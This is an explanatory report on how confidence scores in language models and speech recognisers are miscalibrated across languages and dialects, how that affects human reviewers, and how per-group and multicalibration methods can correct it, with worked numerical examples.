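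With the models' usual explanations, people did only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate, since Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so even a reasonable expectation based on everyday use would have been too high. Longer explanations made people trust an answer more but didn't help them tell whether it was right.

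The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, in which the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where the phrase matched the token probability, people's estimates improved on every measure. The improvement is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs between phrases using the same data, but for GPT-3.5 the estimates were still better than those from the usual explanations when averaged over all the cut-offs tried.

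However, knowing when to doubt an answer didn't help people correct it. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the token probability didn't make their final answers more accurate. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

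Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence also carries over any error in that confidence. If the token probabilities are too high for questions in a dialect, the model will write "I am sure" too often, and readers will probably believe it. This is an inference, because Steyvers and colleagues tested only English.

### Confident wording in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou) measured how often confidently worded answers are wrong and how much people rely on them. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted the models to express their confidence in words. Crowd workers rated these phrases from GPT-4o as weak, moderate or strong, with strong meaning almost complete certainty, as in "It is definitely". Classifiers trained on these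 ratings sorted the Llama models' phrases.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, half of them in English, and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. Because the answer itself was missing, people could judge only by the wording.

| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
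|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: all answers that were wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% | – |
| Strongly worded openings that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% | – |
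| GPT-4o: estimated chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a person relies on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% | – |

(The dashes in the Llama rows mark figures that the paper shows only in a chart. Nobody tested reliance in Mandarin, because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.)

Strong phrases express nearly the same certainty in each language, so a higher error rate among strongly worded answers means more overconfidence. GPT-4o's error rate on these answers was 4 to 7 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English. Much of this reflects lower accuracy, since its overall error rate was also 3 to 5 points higher in those languages. But strong wording was also a weaker sign that an answer was correct. In English, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers had an error rate 41% lower than its answers as a whole, compared with 26% to 35% lower in the other languages.

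These figures come from different samples of questions, because GPT-4o often didn't follow the instruction to comment on its certainty. It did so for 89% of the French questions but only 29% of the English ones and 23% of the Mandarin ones, and Rathi and colleagues left out the rest. The Llama results for German also look odd. The 70B model got only 34% of the German questions right but 46% of the Japanese ones, even though it doesn't officially support Japanese. A fault in the German test may therefore explain some of the model's 66% error rate in that language.

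Reliance didn't vary in the same way as errors. The French group relied on strong wording less than the overall English average, but its members treated French and English phrases much alike, so the low figure probably reflects the people more than the language. The Japanese group relied more on phrases of every strength in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, but readers took those hedges less seriously.

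The last row of the table multiplies GPT-4o's error rate by the reliance rate. The result is about 1.6 times as high for Japanese as for English, because strongly worded answers in Japanese were 1.3 times as likely to be wrong and people were 1.2 times as likely to rely on them. For French, lower reliance offset part of the higher error rate with GPT-4o and all of it with Llama 3.1 70B, so the French and English results for Llama were about equal.

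This multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That may be true of someone who knows nothing about the subject, but an expert would reject some of the wrong answers. The result also covers only strongly worded answers, so it doesn't give the share of all answers that mislead people in each language.

The results suggest that confident wording is more often wrong in languages other than English, and that a warning that works in English may not work in translation. A developer who found that "I think" makes English speakers cautious could easily overestimate how much the equivalent phrase protects Japanese speakers. The study covers only widely used languages and no dialects, so it can't show whether speakers of two dialects react differently to the same phrase.

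### Can reviewers hear the errors?

A reviewer who suspects a word is wrong still has to make out what the speaker said. US certifying bodies require court reporters, who write the official record of a trial, to be 95% or 98% accurate. But Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) found in *Testifying While Black* that court reporters in Philadelphia consistently fell short of this standard when they transcribed African American English.

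The study tested 27 reporters, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of African American English had recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice at high volume, then had ten seconds to transcribe it and paraphrase it in "classroom English". Jones and Kalbfeld, in *Testifying While Black*, a blog post with the same title, give the results:

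| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed entirely correctly | 59.5% |
| Sentences in which errors changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

None of the reporters reached 95%. The figure for paraphrases is uncertain, because the post also gives a 77% failure rate, which would leave only 23% correct. Either way, the reporters understood fewer sentences than they transcribed correctly, and they sometimes misunderstood sentences they had transcribed perfectly.

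Some of the errors were fluent sentences. "He don't be in that neighborhood" means that he isn't usually there, but one reporter transcribed it as "We going to be in this neighborhood" and gave a paraphrase that matched the mistake. This reporter would probably have approved the same transcript if a recogniser had produced it.

The error rate in actual trials may be lower, because the researchers chose sentences for their dialect grammar and the reporters heard them without the surrounding conversation. On the other hand, the reporters said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court. Some of the word errors may also be differences of style, like those Heuser and colleagues found between human transcripts, but style can't explain the changes to who did what, when or where.

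Another weakness is that the published results compare the reporters with their certification standard rather than with their own work on standard English. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (2026) does compare dialects, using the private transcription services that US courts and lawyers use. It found that both human and AI transcription produced more mistakes in Black English than in Standard American English. Amazon's transcribers also disagreed more often about speech from the ZIP codes where its recogniser performed worst.

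There is only indirect evidence for what seems the obvious explanation, unfamiliarity with the dialect. Black court reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, although there was weak evidence that they coped better with the accents. Race is a poor measure of familiarity here, since Black reporters often told the researchers that they didn't speak like the people in the recordings. One white reporter understood every example of stressed "been", which places an event in the distant past. With only 27 reporters, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between groups.

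Researchers could test the effect of familiarity directly by giving the same recordings and instructions to transcribers who know the dialect and transcribers who don't. Heuser and colleagues' comparison included transcribers who knew African American English, but the transcribers followed different conventions, so it can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the conventions. Training might also help. Jones and a company called CulturePoint have developed a course for transcribers, but Jones and Kalbfeld don't report any test of whether it works.

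Reviewers may not realise when they have misunderstood a speaker. Jones told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that people who speak another dialect tend to assume they understand African American English, whether or not they do. This is an expert's opinion, and the published results don't show how sure the court reporters were of each transcript. If Jones is right, reviewers who are asked to flag the passages they find difficult will leave many of their mistakes unflagged.

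### When errors are both hidden and hard to hear

If people check only the words that a threshold sends them, then

share of errors fixed = share of errors sent to reviewers × share of those that reviewers fix

Overconfidence lowers the share of errors that reach reviewers, and unfamiliarity with a dialect probably lowers the share of those that reviewers fix. In the last section's example, the recogniser made 200 errors for group B, and reviewers received 70 of them with the overconfident scores or 176 with calibrated ones. Suppose that reviewers who don't know the dialect fix 70% of the errors they receive, and reviewers who know it fix 90%. The table shows how many of the 200 errors would remain.

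| | Reviewers who don't know the dialect | Reviewers who know it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident scores | 151 | 137 |
| Calibrated scores | 77 | 42 |

Hiring reviewers who know the dialect removes 14 more errors if the scores are overconfident and 35 more if they are calibrated, because overconfident scores keep more errors from reaching reviewers. In this example, calibrating the scores removes more errors than hiring better reviewers, but reviewers then have to check 400 words instead of 160.

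An organisation could instead have people check every word, which would make the confidence scores irrelevant. Reviewers who don't know group B's dialect would leave 60 of the group's 200 errors uncorrected. If they fix 90% of the errors for group A, whose dialect they know, they would leave 10 of its 100. Both groups would get much better transcripts, but group B would have six times as many errors as group A, up from twice as many.

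The estimate of 60 remaining errors could be too low, because the errors a recogniser makes with high confidence may also be the hardest for people to hear. If a recogniser turns "I be" into "I'll be" because it favours standard wording, a reviewer who expects standard wording may hear "I'll be" too. If reviewers check every word but fix only half of the 130 errors that the threshold would have hidden, and 70% of the rest, 86 errors remain.

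Only some steps in this argument have direct evidence:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence fails to mark many of a recogniser's errors | Shown | Kuhn and colleagues' tests of nine recognisers |
| It misses a larger share of errors for some dialects | Inferred | Results from speaker verification and from comparisons of languages |
| Professional transcribers make many mistakes in African American English | Shown | The Philadelphia court reporters |
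| They make them because they don't know the dialect well | Inferred | The kinds of mistakes they made |
| Reviewers fix fewer of a recogniser's errors in such a dialect | Inferred | The court reporters, who wrote their own transcripts and did not correct a machine's |
| The two problems compound each other | Inferred | The arithmetic above |

When a person reviews a machine's draft instead of transcribing from scratch, the draft might supply words they would have missed, or it might lead them to hear words the speaker never said.

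The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override that output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Awareness alone may not achieve much. Kuhn and colleagues told their participants that marked words could be right and unmarked words wrong, but the participants still left about half of the errors in place.

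None of these studies varied dialect and confidence together. An experiment could give the same machine transcripts of speech, some in a dialect and some in a standard variety, to reviewers who know the dialect and reviewers who don't. Some reviewers would see the recogniser's original confidence scores, some scores recalibrated for each dialect, and some no scores. Comparing the share of errors each group fixed would show how much of the harm comes from the scores, how much comes from reviewers not knowing the dialect, and whether correcting one makes the other matter more.

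## How can calibration be corrected for each group?

A developer can correct a group's confidence scores without retraining the system. People check a sample of the group's outputs for errors, and the developer fits a curve that converts each raw score into the share of outputs with that score that were correct.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Most of these curves work on *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of c / (1 − c) for a confidence c. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. *Platt scaling* stretches and shifts the log-odds:

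new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The developer picks the a and b that give the lowest cross-entropy on the checked outputs. A negative b lowers every score, and an a between 0 and 1 pulls scores towards 0.5.

*Temperature scaling* has only one adjustable number, T. It divides the scores z that a model gives to the candidate tokens, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

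A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly without changing which token is most likely. In an earlier example, three candidate words scored 7, 4 and 3, which gave the first a probability of 0.94. With T = 2, that probability falls to 0.74.

The words in the invented group B all had a confidence of 0.90, but only 72% were right. The log-odds are 2.197 for 0.90 and 0.944 for 0.72, so the correction is a shift of about −1.25. The same shift would turn a score of 0.97 into 0.90. Group A's words were right 92% of the time and need a shift of +0.25. If the developer fits one curve to both groups, the best shift is zero, because 90% of their combined words at 0.90 are right.

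Every checked word in this example had the same confidence, so we can't tell from it how to correct other scores. Dividing group B's log-odds by 2.33 would also turn 0.90 into 0.72, but it would turn 0.97 into 0.82 instead of 0.90. A developer needs checked words at several levels of confidence to know which correction is right.

Mistakes in the reference transcripts also distort the correction. If transcribers wrongly mark some of a dialect's correct words as errors, the curve will make a calibrated recogniser underconfident about that dialect.

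A separate correction for each group can still fail if outputs within a group need different corrections. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* shows this for noise. In heavy noise, using the best temperature for each noise level reduced Whisper's ECE only from 0.086 to 0.082. A small network that flagged suspicious tokens and set a temperature for each one reduced it to 0.036. The correction needed may vary as much among speakers who share an accent as it does among tokens at one noise level.

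### A test on six groups of voices

Estevez and colleagues compared one curve for everyone with one curve per group. Their software uses a recorded phrase to estimate the probability that the speaker has a voice disorder. The table gives the version of normalised cross-entropy in which lower is better. A score of 1 is no better than always predicting the group's base rate, which is the share of its members with a disorder.

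| Group | Speakers | With a disorder | No correction | One curve for everyone | One curve per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 14–30 | 420 | 24% | 3.17 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Women 31–55 | 402 | 89% | 3.71 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Women 56 and over | 280 | 93% | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Men 14–30 | 195 | 30% | 2.99 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Men 31–55 | 316 | 69% | 1.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Men 56 and over | 361 | 96% | 2.19 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
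| All together | 1,974 | 68% | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Using one calibration curve for everyone cut the pooled score from 1.80 to 0.65, but four of the six groups still scored above 1. The group's base rate would therefore have given members of those four groups better probabilities than the voice analysis did.

The pooled figure looks good because disorders were far more common in some groups than in others. Given the group sizes, a system that ignored the audio and predicted each group's base rate would have a pooled score of about 0.66, so after the pooled correction the software was barely better than a prediction from age and gender alone. Estevez and colleagues also found that the software's decisions were right 83% of the time, the same rate as a program that used only age range and gender.

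Fitting a separate curve for each group brought every group below 1. For most groups, the result was close to the best possible on the test data with this kind of curve, even though some groups had very few healthy speakers. The likelihood ratios for most groups moved much closer to 1, so a doctor reading them would correctly see that the recording was weak evidence.

But the correction couldn't make the recording stronger evidence. The score was below 0.9 only for men aged 31 to 55. Estevez and colleagues also weighted the software's errors, counting a missed disorder as three times as bad as a false alarm. For women over 30 and men over 55, the corrected software did no better than declaring everyone ill.

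The new probabilities also depend on who was in the collection. After the correction, an older man whose voice gives no evidence either way gets a probability of about 96%, because 96% of the older men in the collection had a disorder. If only 20% of the older men at a clinic have a disorder, he should get 20% there. The clinic could fix this by multiplying the likelihood ratio by its own odds, as described in the first section.

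Estevez and colleagues then retrained the software on equal numbers of healthy and disordered speakers from every group. With a separate curve for each group, the average score over the six groups was 0.88, compared with 0.89 before. Balancing had removed most of the miscalibration in speaker verification, where the systems could already tell speakers apart. The voice disorder software mostly couldn't separate healthy from disordered speakers within a group, and balanced training didn't change that.

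This is partly because many of the younger speakers had only mild disorders. When Estevez and colleagues left out the mild cases, the share of disorders that the software missed fell by 36% for young women and almost to zero for young men. For older speakers, they suspect the problem lies in the network that converts speech into features, which was trained on audiobooks, where older voices are rare. Training the rest of the software on older speakers alone didn't help, though there may have been too few of them.

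### Groups that overlap

Fitting a separate calibration curve for each group can produce conflicting corrections, because people belong to several groups at once. Suppose a recogniser gives a set of words a confidence of 0.80, and 80% of them are right overall, but only 72% are right for speakers of dialect B and 74% for older speakers. For an older speaker of dialect B, one curve would correct the confidence to 0.72 and the other to 0.74, and both could be wrong.

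*Multicalibration* is calibration that holds at once within many groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it together with a procedure for achieving it:

1. Divide the outputs by group and by level of confidence.
2. Find a combination of group and level where confidence differs from the share right.
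3. Change the confidence of those outputs to the share right.
4. Repeat until no remaining difference exceeds a chosen tolerance.

In the version that Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe, each round corrects the combination with the largest value of

share of all outputs × (confidence − share right)²

The next table applies this to the 1,000 words, checking four groups: dialect A, dialect B, younger speakers and older speakers.

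| Speakers | Words | Share right | Confidence at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A, younger | 400 | 88% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Dialect A, older | 200 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dialect B, younger | 200 | 76% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Dialect B, older | 200 | 68% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Round 1 lowers the confidence for dialect B to 0.72. The only younger speakers still at 0.80 speak dialect A, and the model gets 88% of their words right, so round 2 raises their confidence. The last two rounds separate the older and younger speakers at 0.72. Older speakers of dialect B end up with the right confidence even though nobody listed them as a group. This won't always happen, so a developer who cares about a particular intersection of groups should list it.

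The procedure has to stop eventually, because each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the quantity in the formula above, and the Brier score can't fall below zero. Since the corrections lower the Brier score, multicalibration needn't make the scores less accurate, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it increases squared error by at most a small amount.

Multicalibration does need data. In the proof by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of checked outputs that guarantees success barely grows with the number of groups. But halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the outputs needed for that guarantee by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies them by about 45. They also stress that multicalibration can't repair unfairness in the data itself. Transcripts that "correct" a dialect's grammar would be an example.

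### Is multicalibration worth the trouble?

Detommaso and colleagues tested the procedure on language models' answers to six sets of questions, grouped by topic and other kinds of question rather than by kind of speaker. On MMLU, the average Brier score of four models was 0.305 without correction, 0.228 with one Platt-style curve and 0.225 with their best version of multicalibration, so the single curve achieved almost all the improvement. Within each of 16 topics, multicalibration left less calibration error than that curve, but usually only slightly less.

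The basic procedure did worse than the single curve, at 0.252, because it fitted chance patterns in small combinations of group and confidence level. To prevent this, Detommaso and colleagues corrected wide ranges of confidence instead of single levels, used a Platt-style curve for each correction, and stopped as soon as error on separate data was no longer falling or the next combination was too small.

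Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. It hardly improved calibration for the worst-served group in simple neural networks trained on tabular data, such as census records. It helped more with large image and language models and with models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. Even in those cases, Platt scaling or *isotonic regression*, which fits a stepped curve that never goes down, sometimes did nearly as well.

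Multicalibration also uses checked data that could have gone into training the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration (2026)* cites Hansen and colleagues' finding that, on some tasks, ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step.

These results are compatible with the voice disorder study, where one curve left most groups worse off than guessing. One curve is enough if a given score already means about the same thing in every group, and in the voice disorder software it didn't. It therefore makes sense to fit one curve first, measure each group's calibration gap on new data, and add group corrections only where a gap remains.

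The choice of groups matters as much as the procedure, because no developer can calibrate for every conceivable group. Hansen and colleagues point out that, for nearly any imperfect model, someone can define a group on which it is miscalibrated, such as all the outputs it got wrong.

The most useful groups for correcting calibration may be defined by something other than a protected trait, such as how the model reasoned. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a model's answers to computer security questions after calibrating by topic. Answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% were right 74.7% of the time overall, but this figure was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not.

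Adding groups based on the reasoning to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. Groups based on the reasoning also improved calibration across topics when the correction used no topic information. If a recogniser's errors in a dialect have recognisable causes, such as two candidate words that sound alike, correcting for the cause might also narrow the calibration gap between dialects. This is a conjecture, because Fedorova and colleagues didn't test speech or dialects.

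A developer can also let software search for the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It trains decision trees on the model's score and features of each case, such as a user's age and country. The trees find combinations where the score is wrong and correct it, and the process repeats until error on separate data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, the method leaves the scores unchanged.

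In live tests on 27 models at Meta, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. It improved ECE for 86.0% of the models in a wider comparison of more than 120. These results cover each model's users as a whole, so they don't show whether calibration improved for the worst-served users. The method can correct only for groups that its features distinguish. If the features include a speaker's country but nothing related to dialect, it can't separate two dialects spoken in the same country.

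### Small groups

A group with few checked outputs may get a bad correction by chance. When n independent words supply the estimate and a share p of them is right, luck typically moves the estimated shift in log-odds by about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

For group B, with 72% right, this is 0.31 with 50 words and 0.07 with 1,000. The usual remedy is to shrink the group's correction towards the pooled one:

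shift used = (n × group's own shift + k × pooled shift) / (n + k)

Here k is the number of words at which the sampling error in a group's estimate is about as large as the true differences between groups. If groups' true shifts typically differ from the pooled shift by about 0.3, k is roughly 50. The table shows how group B's score of 0.90 changes when the pooled shift is zero and the group's own estimate is exactly right.

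| Checked words from group B | Weight on the group's own shift | Corrected confidence | Remaining overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 18 points |
| 50 | 50% | 0.83 | 11 points |
| 200 | 80% | 0.77 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.73 | 1 point |

Shrinking protects a small group from an extreme correction, but it leaves some of the original error in place, most of all for the groups with the least data. Removing the rest requires more checked words, preferably from many speakers.

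Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, use a related approach for software that compares faces. One version of their method fits a single Platt curve for everyone and adds a local correction, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. They caution that the penalty doesn't guarantee the correction will disappear for kinds of faces missing from the calibration data. An accent missing from the data could likewise get a correction learned from other accents.

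### When nobody knows a speaker's group

Correcting calibration for each group, even with multicalibration, works only if the system can tell which corrections to apply. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All (2024)* explains that the developer has to save multicalibration's corrections as an ordered list and apply them one at a time to each new output, which means checking whether the output belongs to each group on the list.

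The simplest substitute is a proxy such as where someone lives, like the ZIP codes in Amazon's study. Suppose that 75% of the speech from a ZIP code comes from group B and the rest from group A. At a raw score of 0.90, the share right is

0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 92% = 77%

A corrected score of 0.77 is right for the ZIP code as a whole, but it is still 5 points too high for group B and now 15 points too low for group A. The same problem arises with software that guesses a speaker's dialect from the sound, whenever the guess is uncertain.

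*Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict whether a speech recogniser's transcript would contain errors, then retrained it to predict which of the hardest subgroups, if any, an utterance came from. The method needed speakers' personal details only during training. On audiobook recordings, the model misclassified 16% of utterances when there were two hard subgroups and 31% when there were five.

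These subgroups don't have to be groups of people. In a second test, on voice commands, the two hardest subgroups were defined by the command's wording and length. Koudounas and colleagues also only identified the subgroups and didn't recalibrate anything. Their method would help with dialects only if a dialect were among the hardest subgroups and the model could recognise it.

Another option is to leave out group labels and calibrate by position among the embeddings. In Brown and Russell's tests, a single curve gave probabilities that were too high for pairs of Asian faces and too low for pairs of white faces, because the same similarity corresponded to different probabilities of a match in different regions of the embedding space. Their method learns the probability of a match from both the similarity of two faces and the midpoint between their embeddings. If the midpoint is enough to identify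 a group, probabilities that are correct for each midpoint and similarity are also calibrated for that group.

Speaker verification compares embeddings in much the same way, so the method could in principle correct for accents. But fitted models are imperfect, and making them more flexible can worsen the results. On one collection of 6,000 pairs, with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, a version with about half a million parameters reduced the share of true matches found from 63% to 45%. A simpler version raised it from 63% to 70%.

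None of these methods removes the need for labels entirely. To check whether a correction worked for a dialect, an auditor still needs some recordings from people known to speak it.

### Mixed dialects and updated models

Many people switch between dialects, even within a sentence, so a correction based on the speaker's dialect label will sometimes be the wrong one. Multicalibration can instead group utterances by features such as a dropped consonant or a missing "is", even when an utterance has several of them. The system would have to detect these features in the audio, because the transcript may not show them.

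A correction can also go out of date. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only prompts that resemble those in the calibration data. Updating the model can also make a correction wrong, because each correction is fitted to one version's scores. Suppose an update fixes the recogniser's calibration for group B, so that words scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time. If the developer keeps the old shift of −1.25, those scores drop to 0.72, and the recogniser goes from 18 points overconfident to 18 points underconfident on those words.

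After every update, somebody should check calibration on a random sample of words from each group. A sample of 100 independent words would easily reveal an error of 18 points, but about 300 are needed for a good chance of noticing an error of five points.

### Confidence from a model's earlier layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and developers normally read its confidence from the last one. *Beyond the Final Layer* also reads it from earlier layers. The researchers applied the model's output step to the internal state at each layer and recorded the probability that layer gave to the model's final answer. Calibration in English was best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, often from about the 24th of 32 layers onwards, and then worsened.

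The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a way many languages share, and that English-focused training then reshapes the last layers. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't change the training to test it.

They compared several ways of using the earlier layers on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. The table gives ECE and then AUROC.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 | Aya |
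|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 / 0.64 | 0.244 / 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 0.234 / 0.64 | 0.154 / 0.68 |
| Average of layers that beat the last one overall | 0.118 / 0.74 | 0.131 / 0.69 |
| Average of layers chosen for each language | 0.060 / 0.73 | 0.114 / 0.68 |
| Layers and temperature chosen for each language | 0.043 / 0.73 | 0.049 / 0.68 |

A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. It helped Aya, which was overconfident in every language, but not LLaMA3. LLaMA3 was underconfident on average outside English, but its ECE in Chinese (0.42) was larger than its accuracy (0.23), which is possible only if some of its predictions were overconfident.

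Choosing layers for each language worked much better, though some of that gain may come from tuning each language separately rather than from the layers. A fairer test would also fit a separate temperature to the last layer for each language. The earlier layers do help, because averaging the same layers for every language nearly halved the ECE of both models.

A trained selector can also choose a layer for each answer without knowing the language. On maths problems, it cut LLaMA3's average ECE outside English from 0.384 to 0.192, about as low as choosing layers by language did. But ECE in English rose from 0.148 to 0.201, so the gap narrowed partly because calibration in English got worse. On trivia questions, the selector improved calibration outside English only slightly.

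The method adds almost no computing time, but it needs checked answers in each language and access to the model's internal states, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. The researchers say that text that mixes languages remains a problem. The model may also handle a dialect of English differently from another language, since its last layers are best suited to English.

### Why a new curve can't improve ranking

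If a recalibration curve always rises, it keeps outputs in the same order, so the AUROC within a group doesn't change. This is why one temperature left both models' AUROC unchanged in the table above, and why recalibration didn't increase the number of questions in African languages that Grimbly's models could safely answer.

Separate curves can improve the ranking across groups, however. When every word in the invented example had a confidence of 0.90, the pooled AUROC was 0.50. The correction changes the confidence to 0.92 for group A's words and 0.72 for group B's, which raises the pooled AUROC to 0.60. Reviewers with time to check 1,000 of the 10,000 words would now choose group B's and find 280 errors, compared with about 100 if they chose at random. But every word within group B still has the same score, so reviewers with time for only some of that group's words can't use the scores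 to choose among them.

Better ranking within a group requires new information. Information from the earlier layers raised LLaMA3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 or 0.74, but hardly helped Aya. In speech recognition, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a second copy of Whisper to score each word using both the recording and the finished transcript. On English Common Voice recordings, its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the original token probabilities. Its scores also had a higher AUROC than the confidence scores from another company's recogniser (0.94 compared with 0.86), although it hadn't been trained on that recogniser's output.

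This takes much more computation than fitting a curve, because the second model is about as large as the recogniser. Aggarwal and colleagues reported results by collection and language, not by dialect, so a developer would still have to measure how well the new scores rank outputs for each group and then calibrate the scores.

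## What can equal calibration not deliver?

Even if a recogniser's confidence matched its accuracy at every level for every group, speakers would still get unequal results, and more calibration wouldn't help.

Even when scores are equally calibrated, a threshold can let through a higher rate of errors for one group than for another. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and every accepted word has a confidence of either 0.98 or 0.92. Group A has 800 words at 0.98 and 100 at 0.92, while group B has 300 and 500. If the scores are calibrated, 2.7% of group A's accepted words are wrong, compared with 5.8% of group B's. Calibration guarantees only that neither figure exceeds 10%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that such a gap can arise whenever two groups' scores are spread differently.

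### Why error rates differ

A separate threshold for each group could make the accepted words equally reliable, but another error rate would then differ. Let p be the share of a group's words that are right, v the share of its accepted words that are right, and t the share of its right words that the threshold accepts. Then

share of wrong words accepted = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Chouldechova derived this identity for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it holds for any outputs that are either right or wrong. The table applies it to 1,000 words from each of two groups, with v = 0.95 and t = 0.9 for both.

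| | Group A (p = 0.9) | Group B (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Right words | 900 | 800 |
| Wrong words | 100 | 200 |
| Right words accepted | 810 | 720 |
| Wrong words accepted | 43 | 38 |
| Words sent to reviewers | 147 | 242 |
| Share of wrong words accepted | 43% | 19% |

The recogniser is more accurate for group A, yet the threshold misses a much larger share of group A's errors. When 95% of accepted words are right in both groups, one wrong word is accepted for every 19 right ones. Group A has more right words, so slightly more wrong ones are accepted, even though it has only half as many wrong words in total.

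Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't involve a threshold. Applied to words, it concerns three conditions: confidence is calibrated within each group, right words have the same average confidence in both groups, and so do wrong words. The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average confidence equals p. With y for the average confidence of right words and x for that of wrong words,

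p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For group A that is x = 9(1 − y), and for group B it is x = 4(1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the recogniser gives every right word a confidence of 1 and every wrong word a confidence of 0.

The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the recogniser to be equally accurate for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of these two exceptions. Their proof covers systems that aren't given a person's group, so withholding that information doesn't avoid the conflict.

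### When an unequal error rate is unfair

The result became important because of COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Chouldechova analysed data from one Florida county, where COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups, but 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable. To make the false alarm rates equal while keeping the high-risk label equally reliable, COMPAS would have had to rate as low risk about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to let the label's reliability differ between groups.

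A false alarm can take away the freedom of a defendant who would not have reoffended, so that defendant has a strong claim to the same protection as anyone else. This argument does not apply to wrong words in a transcript, where what matters to the speaker is how many errors remain and how much review it takes to remove the others. If reviewers fix every error they see, group A's transcript has 43 errors left and group B's has 38. To lower group A's rate of missed errors from 43% to group B's 19%, reviewers would have to check more of group A's words, leaving 19 errors in group A's transcript and still 38 in group B's. Equalising the rates would therefore give extra help to the group that already has the better recogniser.

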